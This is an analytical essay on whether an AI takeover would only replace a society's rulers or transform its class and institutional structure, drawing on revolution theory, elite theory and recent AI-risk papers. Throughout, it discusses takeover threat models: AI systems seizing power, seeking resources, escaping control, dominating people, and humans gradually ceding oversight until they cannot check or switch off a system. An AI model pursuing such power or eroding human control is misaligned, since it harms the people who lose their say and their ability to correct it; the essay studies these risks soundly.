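# Would an AI takeover change the structure of society or only replace its rulers?

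## What the question asks and how a change of rulers differs from a change of structure

An AI takeover is an event or process in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over a society without its people's consent. Writers on the subject have mostly asked whether a takeover could happen and how to prevent it, and have paid much less attention to the society that would exist afterwards. Every society has a structure of classes, offices and property, which new rulers can either keep and run or abolish.

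Suppose that AI systems gain control of a country's army, banks and government. In one outcome, the finance ministry is still collecting taxes a year later. Nurses work for wages, tenants pay rent, and a court will evict a tenant who stops paying. Shareholders receive their dividends, minus whatever the AI systems take. Ministers stay in office but take instructions from the AI systems. In the other outcome, the AI systems do all the work they want done. Employers have no reason to hire anyone. The tax office has closed because the AI systems need nothing that people could pay, and the deed to a factory is worthless because there is no court to enforce it. Whether people live well or badly in this second outcome, the ministries, firms and wages of the old society no longer have a function.

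The first country has gone through elite replacement, in which new holders take the top positions but the social structure stays the same. The second has gone through structural transformation. Social structure here means class relations and the institutional order. Class relations are who owns the means of production, who works, and on what terms the owners draw income from the workers. The institutional order is the lasting offices, laws and organisations through which a society runs, regardless of who is in charge of them. The ruling elite is the small group that makes a society's binding decisions and takes the largest share of its benefits. Vilfredo Pareto and other elite theorists held that upheavals mostly replace one such group with another, but they were writing about human elites.

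### Routes to a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. The definition above is wider because it also includes power that AI systems gain gradually.

In a sudden seizure, AI systems already built into armies and markets use that position to take control. In gradual disempowerment, a term that Jan Kulveit and co-authors brought into the debate, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, and people lose influence over each at no identifiable moment. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people uses AI systems that obey it to seize power. This is not strictly an AI takeover, since the winners are human, and Bales treats it as a separate danger. But the AI systems might later stop obeying, and people who take orders from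 a machine may be unable to tell whether a person is behind it.

Bales sets out an argument for expecting machines to seize power, though he does not fully endorse it. On this argument, some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, and they will tend to seek money, technology and other all-purpose means because these help with almost any goal. Engineers have not worked out how to ensure that the goals include respect for human flourishing. The systems may also come to outnumber people, outperform them at many tasks and run parts of the economy and the military. Bales describes himself as sceptical about takeover. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Any claim about society after a takeover therefore depends on a premise that remains in doubt.

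### Political and social revolutions

Nobody has observed a society under machine rule, but sociologists have long studied how to distinguish an upheaval that changes a government from one that changes a society. In *France, Russia, China*, the American sociologist Theda Skocpol distinguished social revolutions from coups, rebellions and political revolutions by their combination of thorough structural change and massive class upheaval from below. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), she defined them as "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures", accompanied and partly carried out by class revolts from below. A political revolution changes the state but not the class structure.

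John Foran adopts this definition in full in *Taking Power*. He classes South Africa's change of regime in the 1990s as an enduring revolution, but only a political one, because a mass movement altered the outlines of the state without deeply changing the social structure. He counts Iran's 1979 revolution as social, though he allows that socio-economic change there may not have been fundamental. A coup ranks below both, because even a political revolution requires a popular movement that overthrows the state or regime, according to Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* (2001).

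Skocpol's "state structure" corresponds roughly to the institutional order, and her "class structure" to class relations. A social revolution changes both. A political revolution that remakes the state also counts as structural transformation here, but a partial one, because it leaves the relation between owners and workers unchanged.

Skocpol's requirement of revolt from below fits a machine takeover badly, because AI systems are not a lower class and the population may take no part. Scholars of revolution already disagree over similar human cases. Foran leaves out the fall of Haile Selassie in Ethiopia in 1974 and the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia because the masses took no part, although he grants that significant social change arguably occurred in both. Goodwin lists both countries among the major social revolutions, though his definition also requires mass mobilisation. He notes that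 other scholars have studied "revolutions from above", which involve little or no popular mobilisation before the state falls. A question about the results of a takeover has to allow for such cases, so it makes sense to keep Skocpol's test of structural change but drop her requirement of revolt from below.

Skocpol's account of what causes social revolutions is harder to apply to an AI takeover than her test of their results. She argued that social revolution in France, Russia and China required the collapse or incapacitation of the central administration and army, along with widespread peasant rebellion and political movements among marginal elites. Machines that captured a working state would start with its administration and army intact, as a palace coup does. That gives some reason to expect elite replacement at first. But Skocpol's theory concerned agrarian monarchies, and she never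 applied it to machines, so this inference is a long stretch. She also held that societies never deliberately chose social revolutions but only "backed into" them, and that revolutionary leaders did not always get the changes they had envisaged. If that is also true of machine rulers, their intentions in the first week would be weak evidence about the social order twenty years later.

In *Happy Anniversary?* (2019), George Lawson questions the vaguer words in the definition. He asks how much transformation is enough, and whether to judge it after five years, thirty, or a hundred. He adds that if the change has to be rapid, China's three-decade struggle hardly qualifies. Goodwin concedes that the line between fundamental change and slower, shallower change is a matter of degree. The difficulty is worse for gradual disempowerment, which might take decades and would have no founding date from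 which to count. A claim that the structure "survived" or "ended" can therefore be checked only if it specifies a date and how much change counts.

### Four questions to ask of any upheaval

Skocpol's distinction yields a yardstick once it is broken into plain questions, with one addition.

1. Who rules?
2. Through which offices and laws do they rule?
3. Who owns, and who works?
4. Which families end up where?

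Offices and laws correspond to her state structures, and ownership and work to her class structures. The question about families is added because looking only at positions would miss two possible results. A class can lose its land and legal privileges while its children return as the managers, professors and officials of the new order, or the positions can stay while strangers fill them.

A palace coup changes very little by this measure. Officers of the guard arrest the king, and his cousin takes the throne. The same ministries collect the same taxes under the same laws. Landlords still own the land and peasants still work it. The great families keep their position, apart from a few favourites who lose their estates.

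The French Revolution is nearly the opposite case. According to Skocpol, the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions all made state institutions far more centralised and rational, removed the landed upper class from its local supervision of the peasantry, and reduced or eliminated that class's economic power. Yet in France, Napoleon's empire replaced the republic, and a restored monarchy followed the empire. An observer in 1815 who looked only at who ruled would have seen a Bourbon king and might have concluded that little had changed.

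Lawson bases an objection on this return. If a social revolution must transform the state, he argues, France fails the test. He is right if "the state" means the form of government, but the objection is weaker if it means the administration, much of which the restored kings kept from earlier regimes. Asking separately about rulers and offices removes most of the disagreement, because the answers for France can differ. What became of the noble families is another question, which Skocpol's list does not settle.

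In the second imagined country, where machines do all the work, the question about families hardly makes sense, because no high or low positions remain for a family to reach.

### What people would lose

By definition, a takeover changes who rules. Its effect on everyone else is less obvious and is the main subject of Bales's paper. He separates two meanings of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. The argument that AI systems will seek power concerns this second kind, so inferring directly from it that people lose power when machines gain it confuses the two meanings.

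Bales then distinguishes three possible forms of loss. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A coach who drills a team with the players' consent and for their good has power over them but doesn't dominate them. AI systems that controlled people for the systems' own ends would plausibly dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

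None of the three corresponds exactly to elite replacement or structural transformation. Bales describes an AI system that grows wealthy and directs human labour by employing people, which need not harm their daily lives and might improve them. Class relations would be those of the wage economy, with a new owner. He also describes a future in which humanity keeps control of most of the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. Humanity would be disenfranchised, with no say in the broadest course of events, yet every parliament, firm and landlord on Earth could carry on as before, and even the human rulers might keep their posts.

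Whether an AI takeover would change the structure of society depends largely on how capable the machines are. Bales argues that AI systems have most reason to control people within a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to hold power over humans but can still gain from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Even there, trade may get them the same labour at less risk, because force invites retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Above the zone, machines have little use for people and face little threat from them, but they could still ruin human lives by taking the land and materials people depend on, especially if their goals have no limit in scale or time. Bales does not discuss classes or offices, but his reasoning suggests that an existing order of work and wages would be useful to machine rulers inside the zone and mostly useless to them above it.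 He leaves open whether the zone exists, since any system able to dominate people might already be too capable to need them.

In a note, Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society from the loss of democratic control. He is considering whether disempowerment is always bad, a question he mostly leaves aside, but the distinction also bears on whether a takeover changes a society's structure. Most people under a dictatorship have no say in who governs, so an AI could replace the dictator and leave every office as it was. If voters can no longer remove their rulers, a democracy has already lost part of its institutional order. The new rulers might abolish the vote openly, or they might keep it as a ceremony. In the second case, citizens would keep their de jure power, which rules and offices assign, while the AIs would hold de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons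 or organisation. The same kind of takeover can therefore replace only the elite in one country but also change the structure of another.

### If humanity does not survive

Much of the alarm about AI concerns human extinction. Bales sets extinction aside but notes that it and disenfranchisement could each lead to the other. People who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions that affect it, and machine rule would remove that safeguard. Extinction would very likely end human influence, unless people left behind a plan that machines then carried out.

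If humanity dies out, its social structure ends too, whatever the AI's goals. Class relations need people who own and people who work, offices need holders, and families need members. One could call this the most complete structural change possible, but it doesn't contradict the view that a takeover would only replace the rulers, because that view is about the social order survivors would live under. The dispute is about takeovers that leave enough people alive to form a society.

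## The view that only the rulers would change

The most conservative forecast of life after a takeover is that AI systems would replace ministers and leading shareholders, while the ministries, firms and courts beneath them carried on. The forecast draws on theories about human politics, most of them around a century old. Elite theorists argued that a minority governs every large society, so an upheaval can only replace one minority with another. Max Weber and Alexis de Tocqueville argued that a state's administration can outlast the people who command it.

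### Why a minority rules

Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist who turned to sociology, started from the belief that people differ in ability. He called those who score highest in their own branch of activity the "elite", and those among them who play a considerable part in government the "governing elite". In his theory of the circulation of elites, a regime falls when one elite displaces another, and ordinary people take part mainly as followers of either side. A governing elite lasts as long as it absorbs gifted outsiders. If it shuts them out, pressure builds until it admits them or a more capable group takes power by force.

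Pareto never quite settled whether ability or position makes someone part of the elite, though he knew that inherited wealth and family connections keep mediocre people at the top. This makes his theory awkward to apply to machines. AI systems that govern better than ministers would belong to the elite before any takeover if ability is the test, but only after taking office if position is.

Pareto's contemporary Gaetano Mosca emphasised organisation more than Pareto did. A small group can agree on a plan and act on it together, while the members of the unorganised majority each face that group alone. The rulers justify their position with what Mosca called a political formula, such as the divine right of kings or the sovereignty of the people. New rulers can introduce their own formula or govern under the old one.

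Robert Michels worked out the most detailed mechanism. He studied the German Social Democrats, his former party, a mass socialist organization that professed democracy. In *Oligarchy* (1966), an English selection from his *Political Parties* (1911), Michels starts from the fact that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one hall or settle every dispute themselves, so they choose delegates.

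At first the members control these delegates closely. An early league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and its representative could not open wage talks without a written authority signed by every member. Many English trade unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. But as an organisation grows, its work requires knowledge of law, finance and parliamentary procedure that members with jobs have no time to acquire. So the delegates become full-time salaried professionals, committees decide the important questions in private, and the members receive only summary reports.

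By then the members cannot replace their leaders at short notice, and the leaders know it. Michels regarded a leader's indispensability as the main source of his power, and he described how leaders exploited it by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a disagreement with the party's members over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" holds that organization leads to oligarchy.

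It is doubtful that Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" deserves to be called a law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties, but a tendency allows exceptions. Michels himself wrote that leaders' power is limited because members, though they cannot do without leaders, can replace them. A sensible leader therefore watches for rivals and keeps in touch with members' opinions.

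### Offices that outlast their holders

Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (translated 1968) gives a reason why a new ruling minority would keep the old offices. Theories of why some minority always rules do not explain this. In Weber's account of modern bureaucracy, trained officials work full time within fixed areas of authority, follow general rules that a newcomer can learn, and keep written files. Their duty is to the purpose of the office, whereas a feudal vassal's was to a particular lord. The bureaucracy therefore works for anybody who knows how to gain control of it. Weber wrote that an enemy who occupies a country with a well-ordered civil service "merely needs to change the top officials".

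Weber's other example was Bismarck, who spent his long years in power making his fellow ministers completely dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they kept running their departments as if nothing much had happened.

The population cannot easily replace such an apparatus, because it rests on training and a division of labour that nobody can improvise. Weber thought that habit mattered even more than paperwork. People would keep following the accustomed rules even without public documents, so he called followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin naive for hoping to end domination by destroying them. The state also controlled the telegraph and other modern means of communication. For these reasons, and citing France as proof, he expected the forcible creation of entirely new forms of authority to become less and less possible, and coups to replace revolutions.

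Weber's claim is about a state apparatus in working order, so Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 do not refute it. In both, as Skocpol argued, the old administration and army had broken down. For the same reason, the claim is little help in predicting what would follow a takeover that wrecks the state first.

Weber also doubted that a bureaucracy always obeys its ruler. In his view, a political master is a dilettante facing trained experts, and the officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret. According to the essay *Max Weber*, he attacked the Prussian bureaucracy's claim to be a neutral servant of society and insisted that every bureaucracy has interests of its own. Hummel pairs Weber's remark about coups with his bolder claim that the bureaucracy is the actual ruler of a modern state. If that is right, replacing the people at the top may leave much of the real power with the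 bureaucracy.

Tocqueville had made a related argument about France in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). The French depended on a powerful central government both before and after 1789, although the revolutionaries believed they had broken with the past. Control of that government passed from the monarchy to the people's representatives and then to an autocrat. Tocqueville's account only partly supports the elite-replacement view, however, because he counted the suppression of feudal institutions as the Revolution's chief permanent achievement.

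### Burnham's managers and Orwell's criticism

In the 1940s the American political theorist James Burnham turned the Italians' ideas into a forecast. George Orwell's *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) summarised the forecast and then attacked it. In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham argued that capitalism was disappearing but socialism would not replace it. He thought power was passing to the people who actually controlled production, whom he called managers: business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers. He predicted that they would eliminate the capitalists, crush the workers and abolish private property without establishing common ownership. His next book, *The Machiavellians*, explained the ideas of Pareto, Mosca and Michels and reduced all historical change to the replacement of one ruling class by another.

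Burnham's managers are hard to reconcile with the view that only the rulers would change. They fit the elite theorists' pattern, since one minority displaces another, but their society also abolishes private property, which changes its class relations and therefore its structure. Even if elite theory is true without exception, it guarantees only that some minority will rule after an upheaval, and that minority may run a very different society.

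Orwell agreed with Burnham that the general drift of the previous fifty years had been towards oligarchy, and he thought Burnham's theory explained recent Soviet history better than any other. *The road from Eton College* (Flewers, 2025) names Burnham as a major influence on Orwell's fear of a totalitarian future. But Orwell also checked Burnham's predictions and found that he kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Burnham had written that Germany would win the war, that it would leave the Soviet Union alone until it had beaten Britain, and that the Soviet Union would then break apart. By the winter of 1944–45 he was writing that the Soviet Union was close to conquering all of Eurasia.

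Orwell blamed Burnham's mistaken predictions on a worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. It also led Burnham to expect sudden and complete change, although any epoch contains a great deal of the one before. Orwell's point that history moves slowly supports the view that old institutions would survive a takeover for a while. The errors he found in Burnham's predictions are a reason to distrust confident descriptions of the final result.

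Orwell's deeper objection concerned industrial machinery. In Machiavelli's time, he argued, production was so primitive that most people had to do exhausting manual work, and civilisation depended on freeing a few from it. Machinery had removed that justification for class divisions. Burnham assumed that the division into rulers and ruled served the same purpose in all ages, and never asked why people want power. He also inferred that because a society of free and equal people had never existed, it never could. Orwell remarked that by the same reasoning one could have proved in 1900 that aeroplanes were impossible.

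Orwell found this hopeful because machines made equality possible. If AI systems ruled and did all the work, they would remove the old need for a labouring class, but that alone would not make anyone free.

### The argument applied to machines

None of these writers considered AI systems as rulers. Put together and applied to machines, their theories yield an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

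1. A minority runs every large society.
2. Working institutions are cheaper to take over than to replace.
3. A machine elite could run the existing institutions.
4. So a machine elite would keep them.

The claim that minorities rule is well supported among humans, at least as a tendency, but it rests on human limits. Michels cited the size of halls, the reach of an orator's voice and the hours that members spend at work. AI systems that exchange information quickly and do not tire might govern themselves in some other way. They might also outnumber people, and then they would not be a minority. This only slightly weakens the argument, since people would be shut out either way. A more serious weakness is that minority rule is compatible with almost any class structure, as the example of Burnham's managers showed.

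Michels's mechanism, by contrast, fits delegation to machines well. Suppose a city council hands its housing applications to an AI system. In the first month, clerks check every decision against the file, but two years later they read only a weekly summary. By then the people who knew the rules have retired or moved to other work, so when a councillor objects to a decision, nobody can say what the right one would have been. The council still has the legal power to switch the system off, but it leaves the system on because it cannot take the work back before the next rents fall due.

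*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar warning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He told the US Senate that as AI systems become faster and more cost-effective than people, organisations may increasingly rely on them to make decisions, and people may lose control by gradually handing it over. Bengio did not cite Michels, but the steps he described are much the same. The mechanism does not require an ambitious machine. Michels described at length how leaders cling to office, but he concluded that the technical need for leadership would be the principal cause of oligarchy even if they did not.

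Weber's work contains an objection to this use of Michels. He pointed out that being indispensable does not by itself give anyone power. Slaves were indispensable wherever they did the work that free men shunned, and they did not rule. Michels's leaders seem to have differed from slaves because they made decisions that others could not check, and could threaten to leave. An AI system that only carries out instructions is closer to the slave's position, however much work it does, but it comes closer to the party leader's when it chooses between options that its nominal masters no longer understand. The council in the example could perhaps buy a rival system, just as party members could elect a different leader, but it would still depend on a machine to run its housing.

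### What makes an institution worth keeping

The argument depends mostly on the premise about cost. Weber's account strongly supports this premise for a human conqueror. An occupier who keeps the tax office inherits its records, its trained staff and a population in the habit of paying. The occupier wants revenue immediately, and building all this from nothing would take years.

But the comparison assumes that the new rulers want what the institution produces. Taking over a tax office is easier than founding another one, but doing without one is easier still. Weber included this condition when he explained that officials keep working under an occupier because everyone, above all the enemy, has a vital interest in the apparatus. An occupying army needs food, money and order. Machine rulers might need the power grid, the ports and the chip factories, and have no use for schools or pension offices.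 In that case, the premise would predict that the institutions that keep machines running outlast those that keep people alive and educated.

In the most pessimistic forecasts, even this much would not last. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" expect a superintelligent AI, one that surpasses the brightest humans in every domain, to escape control and divert resources from human use, perhaps until data centres cover the planet. This forecast rests on assumptions about machines' goals that nobody has yet been able to test. But the premise about cost does not count against it, because an AI ruler that wants the land under a ministry has no reason to preserve the ministry.

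The advantage of keeping an old institution also depends on how hard it is to replace. In Weber's account, a bureaucracy is hard to replace because its officials took years to acquire their training and habits. Software, however, can be copied instead of being trained again for each job. As AI systems become able to do officials' work, old institutions become easier to replace and there is less reason to keep them. The two premises about institutions are therefore in tension. AI systems would depend on a ministry's existing staff while they were too limited to run it themselves, but once they could run it easily, they might have little use for an organisation designed to coordinate people.

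Weber's description of office work suggests that AI rulers could run a bureaucracy. The rules are general and learnable, the records are written, and he thought that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it excludes love, hatred and every personal feeling from its business. But he did not think that rules cover everything. He noted that his contemporaries angrily rejected the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees and delivers a verdict, and that the law sometimes directs judges to consider the individual case. AI rulers would therefore need judgement as well as rules. Weber considered human rulers dilettantes, but AI rulers might soon overcome that weakness if they could read every file in every department.

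Whether only the rulers would change depends largely on what "running" an institution means. If the machines give orders to human officials, the result is like Weber's occupied country, where the offices and salaries stay the same under new masters. This arrangement would still require officials and citizens to obey, and a political formula that they accept from a parliament might not persuade them when it comes from a machine. If the machines replace the officials, the offices may keep their names and powers, but the officials lose their livelihoods. If private employers did the same, few people would still work for wages, and class relations would have changed even though the institutions looked intact. The premise that machines can run institutions is more plausible in this second sense, but it then gives much less support to the conclusion that only the rulers would change.

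The argument's conclusion follows only if the machines continue to want what the existing institutions produce and to need people to produce it. This might well be true early in a takeover that leaves the state intact, especially if the machines still depend on human labour, as in the "Goldilocks zone" that Bales describes. The theorists of elites and bureaucracy offer no reason to think it would remain true. They did not need to, because every ruler they studied depended on other people.

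### Whether a change of masters matters

Some readers of elite theory also conclude that most people have little to lose from an AI takeover. Michels wrote that the mass will never rule except in the abstract. Burnham held that the masses return to servitude after each great revolution, once a new class has used their hopes to win power. These readers reason that if ordinary people never ruled, a machine takeover could not deprive them of rule and would only replace their rulers.

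Some evidence suggests that voters have little influence even in a democracy. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy on 1,779 issues with the preferences of different groups. They concluded that economic elites and organised business interests had substantial independent influence, and average citizens little or none. But critics who reanalysed the same data found that when the rich and the middle class disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people have no power to lose.

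The classical theorists also saw differences among systems of minority rule. Weber agreed that the people as a shapeless mass never govern a large association, but he wrote that democratisation changes how leaders are selected and how much groups among the people can influence them through public opinion. Michels's party leaders were under a similar constraint because they had to fear a rival with a popular cause. Machine rulers might face no such rivals, since nobody knows whether a machine elite would circulate. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model, elites can keep de facto power when the constitution changes, but citizens may still gain something from the change.

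The strongest reply is that rulers differ in what they need from their subjects. In a fable by the Roman writer Phaedrus, an old man urges his donkey to run from an approaching enemy. The donkey asks whether the victor will make it carry two packs. When the old man says no, the donkey stays, since it will carry one pack whoever owns it. This reasoning is sound as long as the new owner needs donkeys. Human conquerors have usually wanted taxes, labour and soldiers, so they have had some reason to keep the population alive and working.

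Even so, people have cared who ruled them. Orwell observed that some of the smaller European states might conceivably have accepted Hitler's New Order if the Germans had kept some of their promises. Instead, German rule aroused such hatred that, after about the beginning of 1941, getting rid of the Germans was a sufficient war aim. Many of the people who came to hate German rule had had little say in government before the occupation.

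The difference could be larger where rulers hardly need people at all. Amadori and colleagues report an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that governments which get their wealth from oil depend less on a productive, educated population, and so have less reason to provide schools, infrastructure or freedom. Drago and Laine fear that AI workers could have the same effect in every industry. They call this the "intelligence curse", and it applies to human rulers as much as to machines. If they are right, the elite theorists' indifference to who rules was reasonable only while all rulers depended on the people they ruled.

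### The "replacement doctrine" is a different forecast

Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the expectation that AI will take over some or most of the tasks that people now perform, and do them faster and more cheaply, without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. Sovereign states would remain, labour and capital would still be meaningful categories, and people would stay in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. The name could be confused with the view that only the rulers would change, but in this forecast AI replaces workers and no AI system seizes power.

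Supporters of the replacement doctrine and people who expect machines to replace the elite both expect the old institutions to survive, but for nearly opposite reasons. Supporters of the doctrine think AI will not be transformative enough to end the present order, while those who expect a machine elite think AI systems will be powerful enough to conquer that order and will find it useful. Evidence that progress is slow would therefore support the replacement doctrine but make a machine elite less likely.

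The replacement doctrine does not imply that the social structure will stay as it is. Amadori and colleagues place the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in this camp, and both expect new jobs to appear as old ones change. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances. If it does, most people will lose the wages they live on, which proposals such as a universal basic income are meant to replace. Class relations would then have changed profoundly even if the same governments stayed in office and no AI took over.

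## The view that the whole structure would change

Rulers who no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers have less reason to keep the institutions that grew up around them. Several economists and AI researchers have built forecasts of radical social change on this idea, though most of them had human rulers in mind, or no particular rulers at all. Applied to AI systems that have taken power, the argument runs in four steps:

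1. Rulers conceded schools, votes and welfare partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. Advanced AI can do the work, generate the revenue and fight the wars.
3. Rulers who control such AI, or who are such AI, therefore lose that reason for the concessions.
4. Employers and workers are classes because one group buys the other's labour. When the buying stops, both classes disappear.

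Losing the concessions would change society's institutions, and an end to hiring would change its class relations. Either could happen without the other. A government might abolish elections while most people still have jobs, or pay a generous pension to a population that nobody employs.

### Why rulers made concessions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing much of the growth of responsive government to the state's reliance on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that competes with its neighbours benefits from an educated workforce and a motivated army, so it has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators also need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the regime.

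However, being needed has often given people very little power. borretti.me's *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* points out that medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, illiterate and scattered. Soviet workers could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every means of communication. The essay concludes that a group has political power if it can coordinate and can either threaten violence or withhold vital work.

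In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution rather than because they needed labour. Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. In some years the poor could carry out a revolution, and in others they would lose too much by it. When revolution threatens, the elite can offer money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes in quiet years too.

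Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. Income inequality fell, partly because more workers had skills and partly because of redistribution. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything, dropped from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a change in elite values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class probably also helped widen the vote. But they think the threat of revolution was the major factor in extending it to poorer citizens in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

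If they are right, replacing workers with AI would not be enough to let rulers ignore the population, because rulers who don't need workers may still fear a revolt. AI would also have to remove that danger. Kulveit and colleagues think it could, since a state with advanced AI might detect unrest early and would not rely on soldiers who could refuse to shoot.

The model also applies to the years before AI replaces workers, although Acemoglu and Robinson did not write about AI. People who will soon lose the power to revolt should distrust a promise of future payments, such as a universal basic income, because whoever makes the promise will soon have no need to keep it. But the model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson know that coups happen, but they argue that excluding people is hard once they can vote and have formed parties. So an incentive that would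 have stopped an elite from granting the vote in 1867 may be too weak to make one abolish it now.

### What a strike puts at risk

Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning about concessions. Suppose rulers tax an output of 100 at 30 per cent, and people produce 90 of it while machines produce 10. A general strike would put 27 of the rulers' revenue at risk. If better schools cost 5 and would prevent the strike, paying for them leaves the rulers 22 better off.

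If people instead produce only 1 and machines produce 99, the same strike puts 0.3 at risk and the schools still cost 5, so rulers who care only about revenue will let the people strike. In this example, the schools cost more than the strike puts at risk once people produce less than about 17.

The example assumes that the strike is certain without the schools. If the chance of a strike were only one in ten, the expected loss would be 2.7 even when people produced 90, and the schools would not be worth funding. This is the same point as the one about peasants and Soviet workers, who produced nearly everything but could seldom organise.

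It also assumes that one person's output does not depend on another's. If the people who produce the last 1 are the engineers who keep the power stations running, their strike could stop the machines and put the whole 30 at risk. According to borretti.me, services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, yet strikers in the remaining 20 per cent can paralyse the country. If all the world's podcasters went on strike, by contrast, nothing would happen. People's leverage is therefore better measured by what they could bring to a halt than by their share of output.

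Suppose AI raises total output to 10,000 while people still produce 1. Revenue is now 3,000, and the schools cost the rulers a six-hundredth of it. The concession still loses them money, but so little of their revenue that even a slight liking for people would be enough for them to grant it.

### Owners without workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes what could happen if the rulers had no such liking. Owners of capital, skilled professionals and labourers have always depended on one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, would end that dependence if it came with capable humanoid robots. The elite would then have no material interest in the population's health, skills or welfare. Carvalho calls this change a "phase transition", the physics term for changes such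 as water turning to ice, because it would replace the existing political and economic balance rather than just disturb it.

He compares the result with feudalism, which looks more humane. A feudal lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food or run his estate. He needed peasants, a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, so he could not withdraw from the people who worked for him, and custom bound him to protect them.

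Carvalho's modern equivalent is a family that owns a car factory. The family now sells cars, spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and pays corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow the food, sew the clothes and do the housework. It would no longer sell cars or hire anyone, and with no market transactions, the state would have nothing to tax. If many rich families did this, they could withdraw from the rest of society into what Carvalho calls "isolated palace households". They would have no reason to pay for a basic income, and some reason to dismantle public education, health care, pensions and unemployment insurance.

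Carvalho adds a mechanism that could speed this up without any improvement in AI. A high-school student who reads that a program now beats 85 per cent of human coders is less likely to learn to code. The same program might then beat 95 per cent of coders in the next generation, which would give firms more reason to use AI and students even less reason to study.

Carvalho presents this scenario as unlikely but catastrophic, and he proposes measures such as stricter competition policy to prevent it. Parts of it look questionable. A household that makes its own robots still needs chips, metals and energy, and Carvalho allows that families might withdraw from the market only partially, or trade within an exclusive club. His elite also keeps its property, so ownership would survive the end of employment.

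Carvalho's rulers are human, and he sets aside the danger of people losing control of AI, so applying his argument to machine rulers goes beyond what he claims. In some respects the argument fits mach ​ines better than it fits his families, because AI systems need no cooks or doctors and have no social ties to cut. Carvalho has to explain how a human elite would lose its empathy and its sense of shared nationality, but machine rulers might never have had either.

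### A working class that nobody hires

In Marx's account of capitalism, workers form a class because they own no means of production and must sell their labour to the people who do. If those owners stop hiring for good, the relation between employer and worker ends, and the former workers are no longer a working class, though they may be as poor as before.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production (2026)* turns this into a model. It assumes, as Marx did, that only living labour creates new value, while machines pass on value that already exists. As firms adopt AGI, they spend less on wages and more on machines, and production uses less living labour. Many economists reject Marx's theory of value, but the point about class doesn't depend on it, because a class of wage workers can't exist without wages.

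*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same change in the Global South as a move from exploitation to exclusion. Colonial rule was brutal, but it depended on people's labour, while an economy run by AGI might not need the labour, markets or political cooperation of poor countries. People excluded in this way could not put pressure on those in power by withholding their labour, as exploited workers can by striking.

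All of this assumes that AI can replace people in nearly everything they do. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, shows how much depends on that assumption, perhaps more clearly than he intended. He argues that AGI dissolves the boundary between labour and capital because it can both do the work and manage the investment. He measures its economic power by the share of total income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital. One of his formulas for output is

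Q = A · L^α · M^β · K^γ · N^δ

where L is human labour, M is AGI labour, K is human-owned capital and N is AGI-owned capital. (He uses longer symbols for M and N.) A stands for general productivity, and the exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. In a formula of this type, known as Cobb–Douglas, each input earns a fixed fraction of total income. AGI's share is therefore (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ), no matter how many machines there are. Adding machines would even raise human wages, because each worker would earn a fixed fraction of a larger output. People lose ground only if β and δ rise relative to α and γ, which is how Stiefenhofer gets his shift of power. In another of his formulas, production needs every input in fixed proportions, and AGI cannot replace people at all. The algebra shows what follows from each assumption about AI and work, but it can't show which assumption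 is true.

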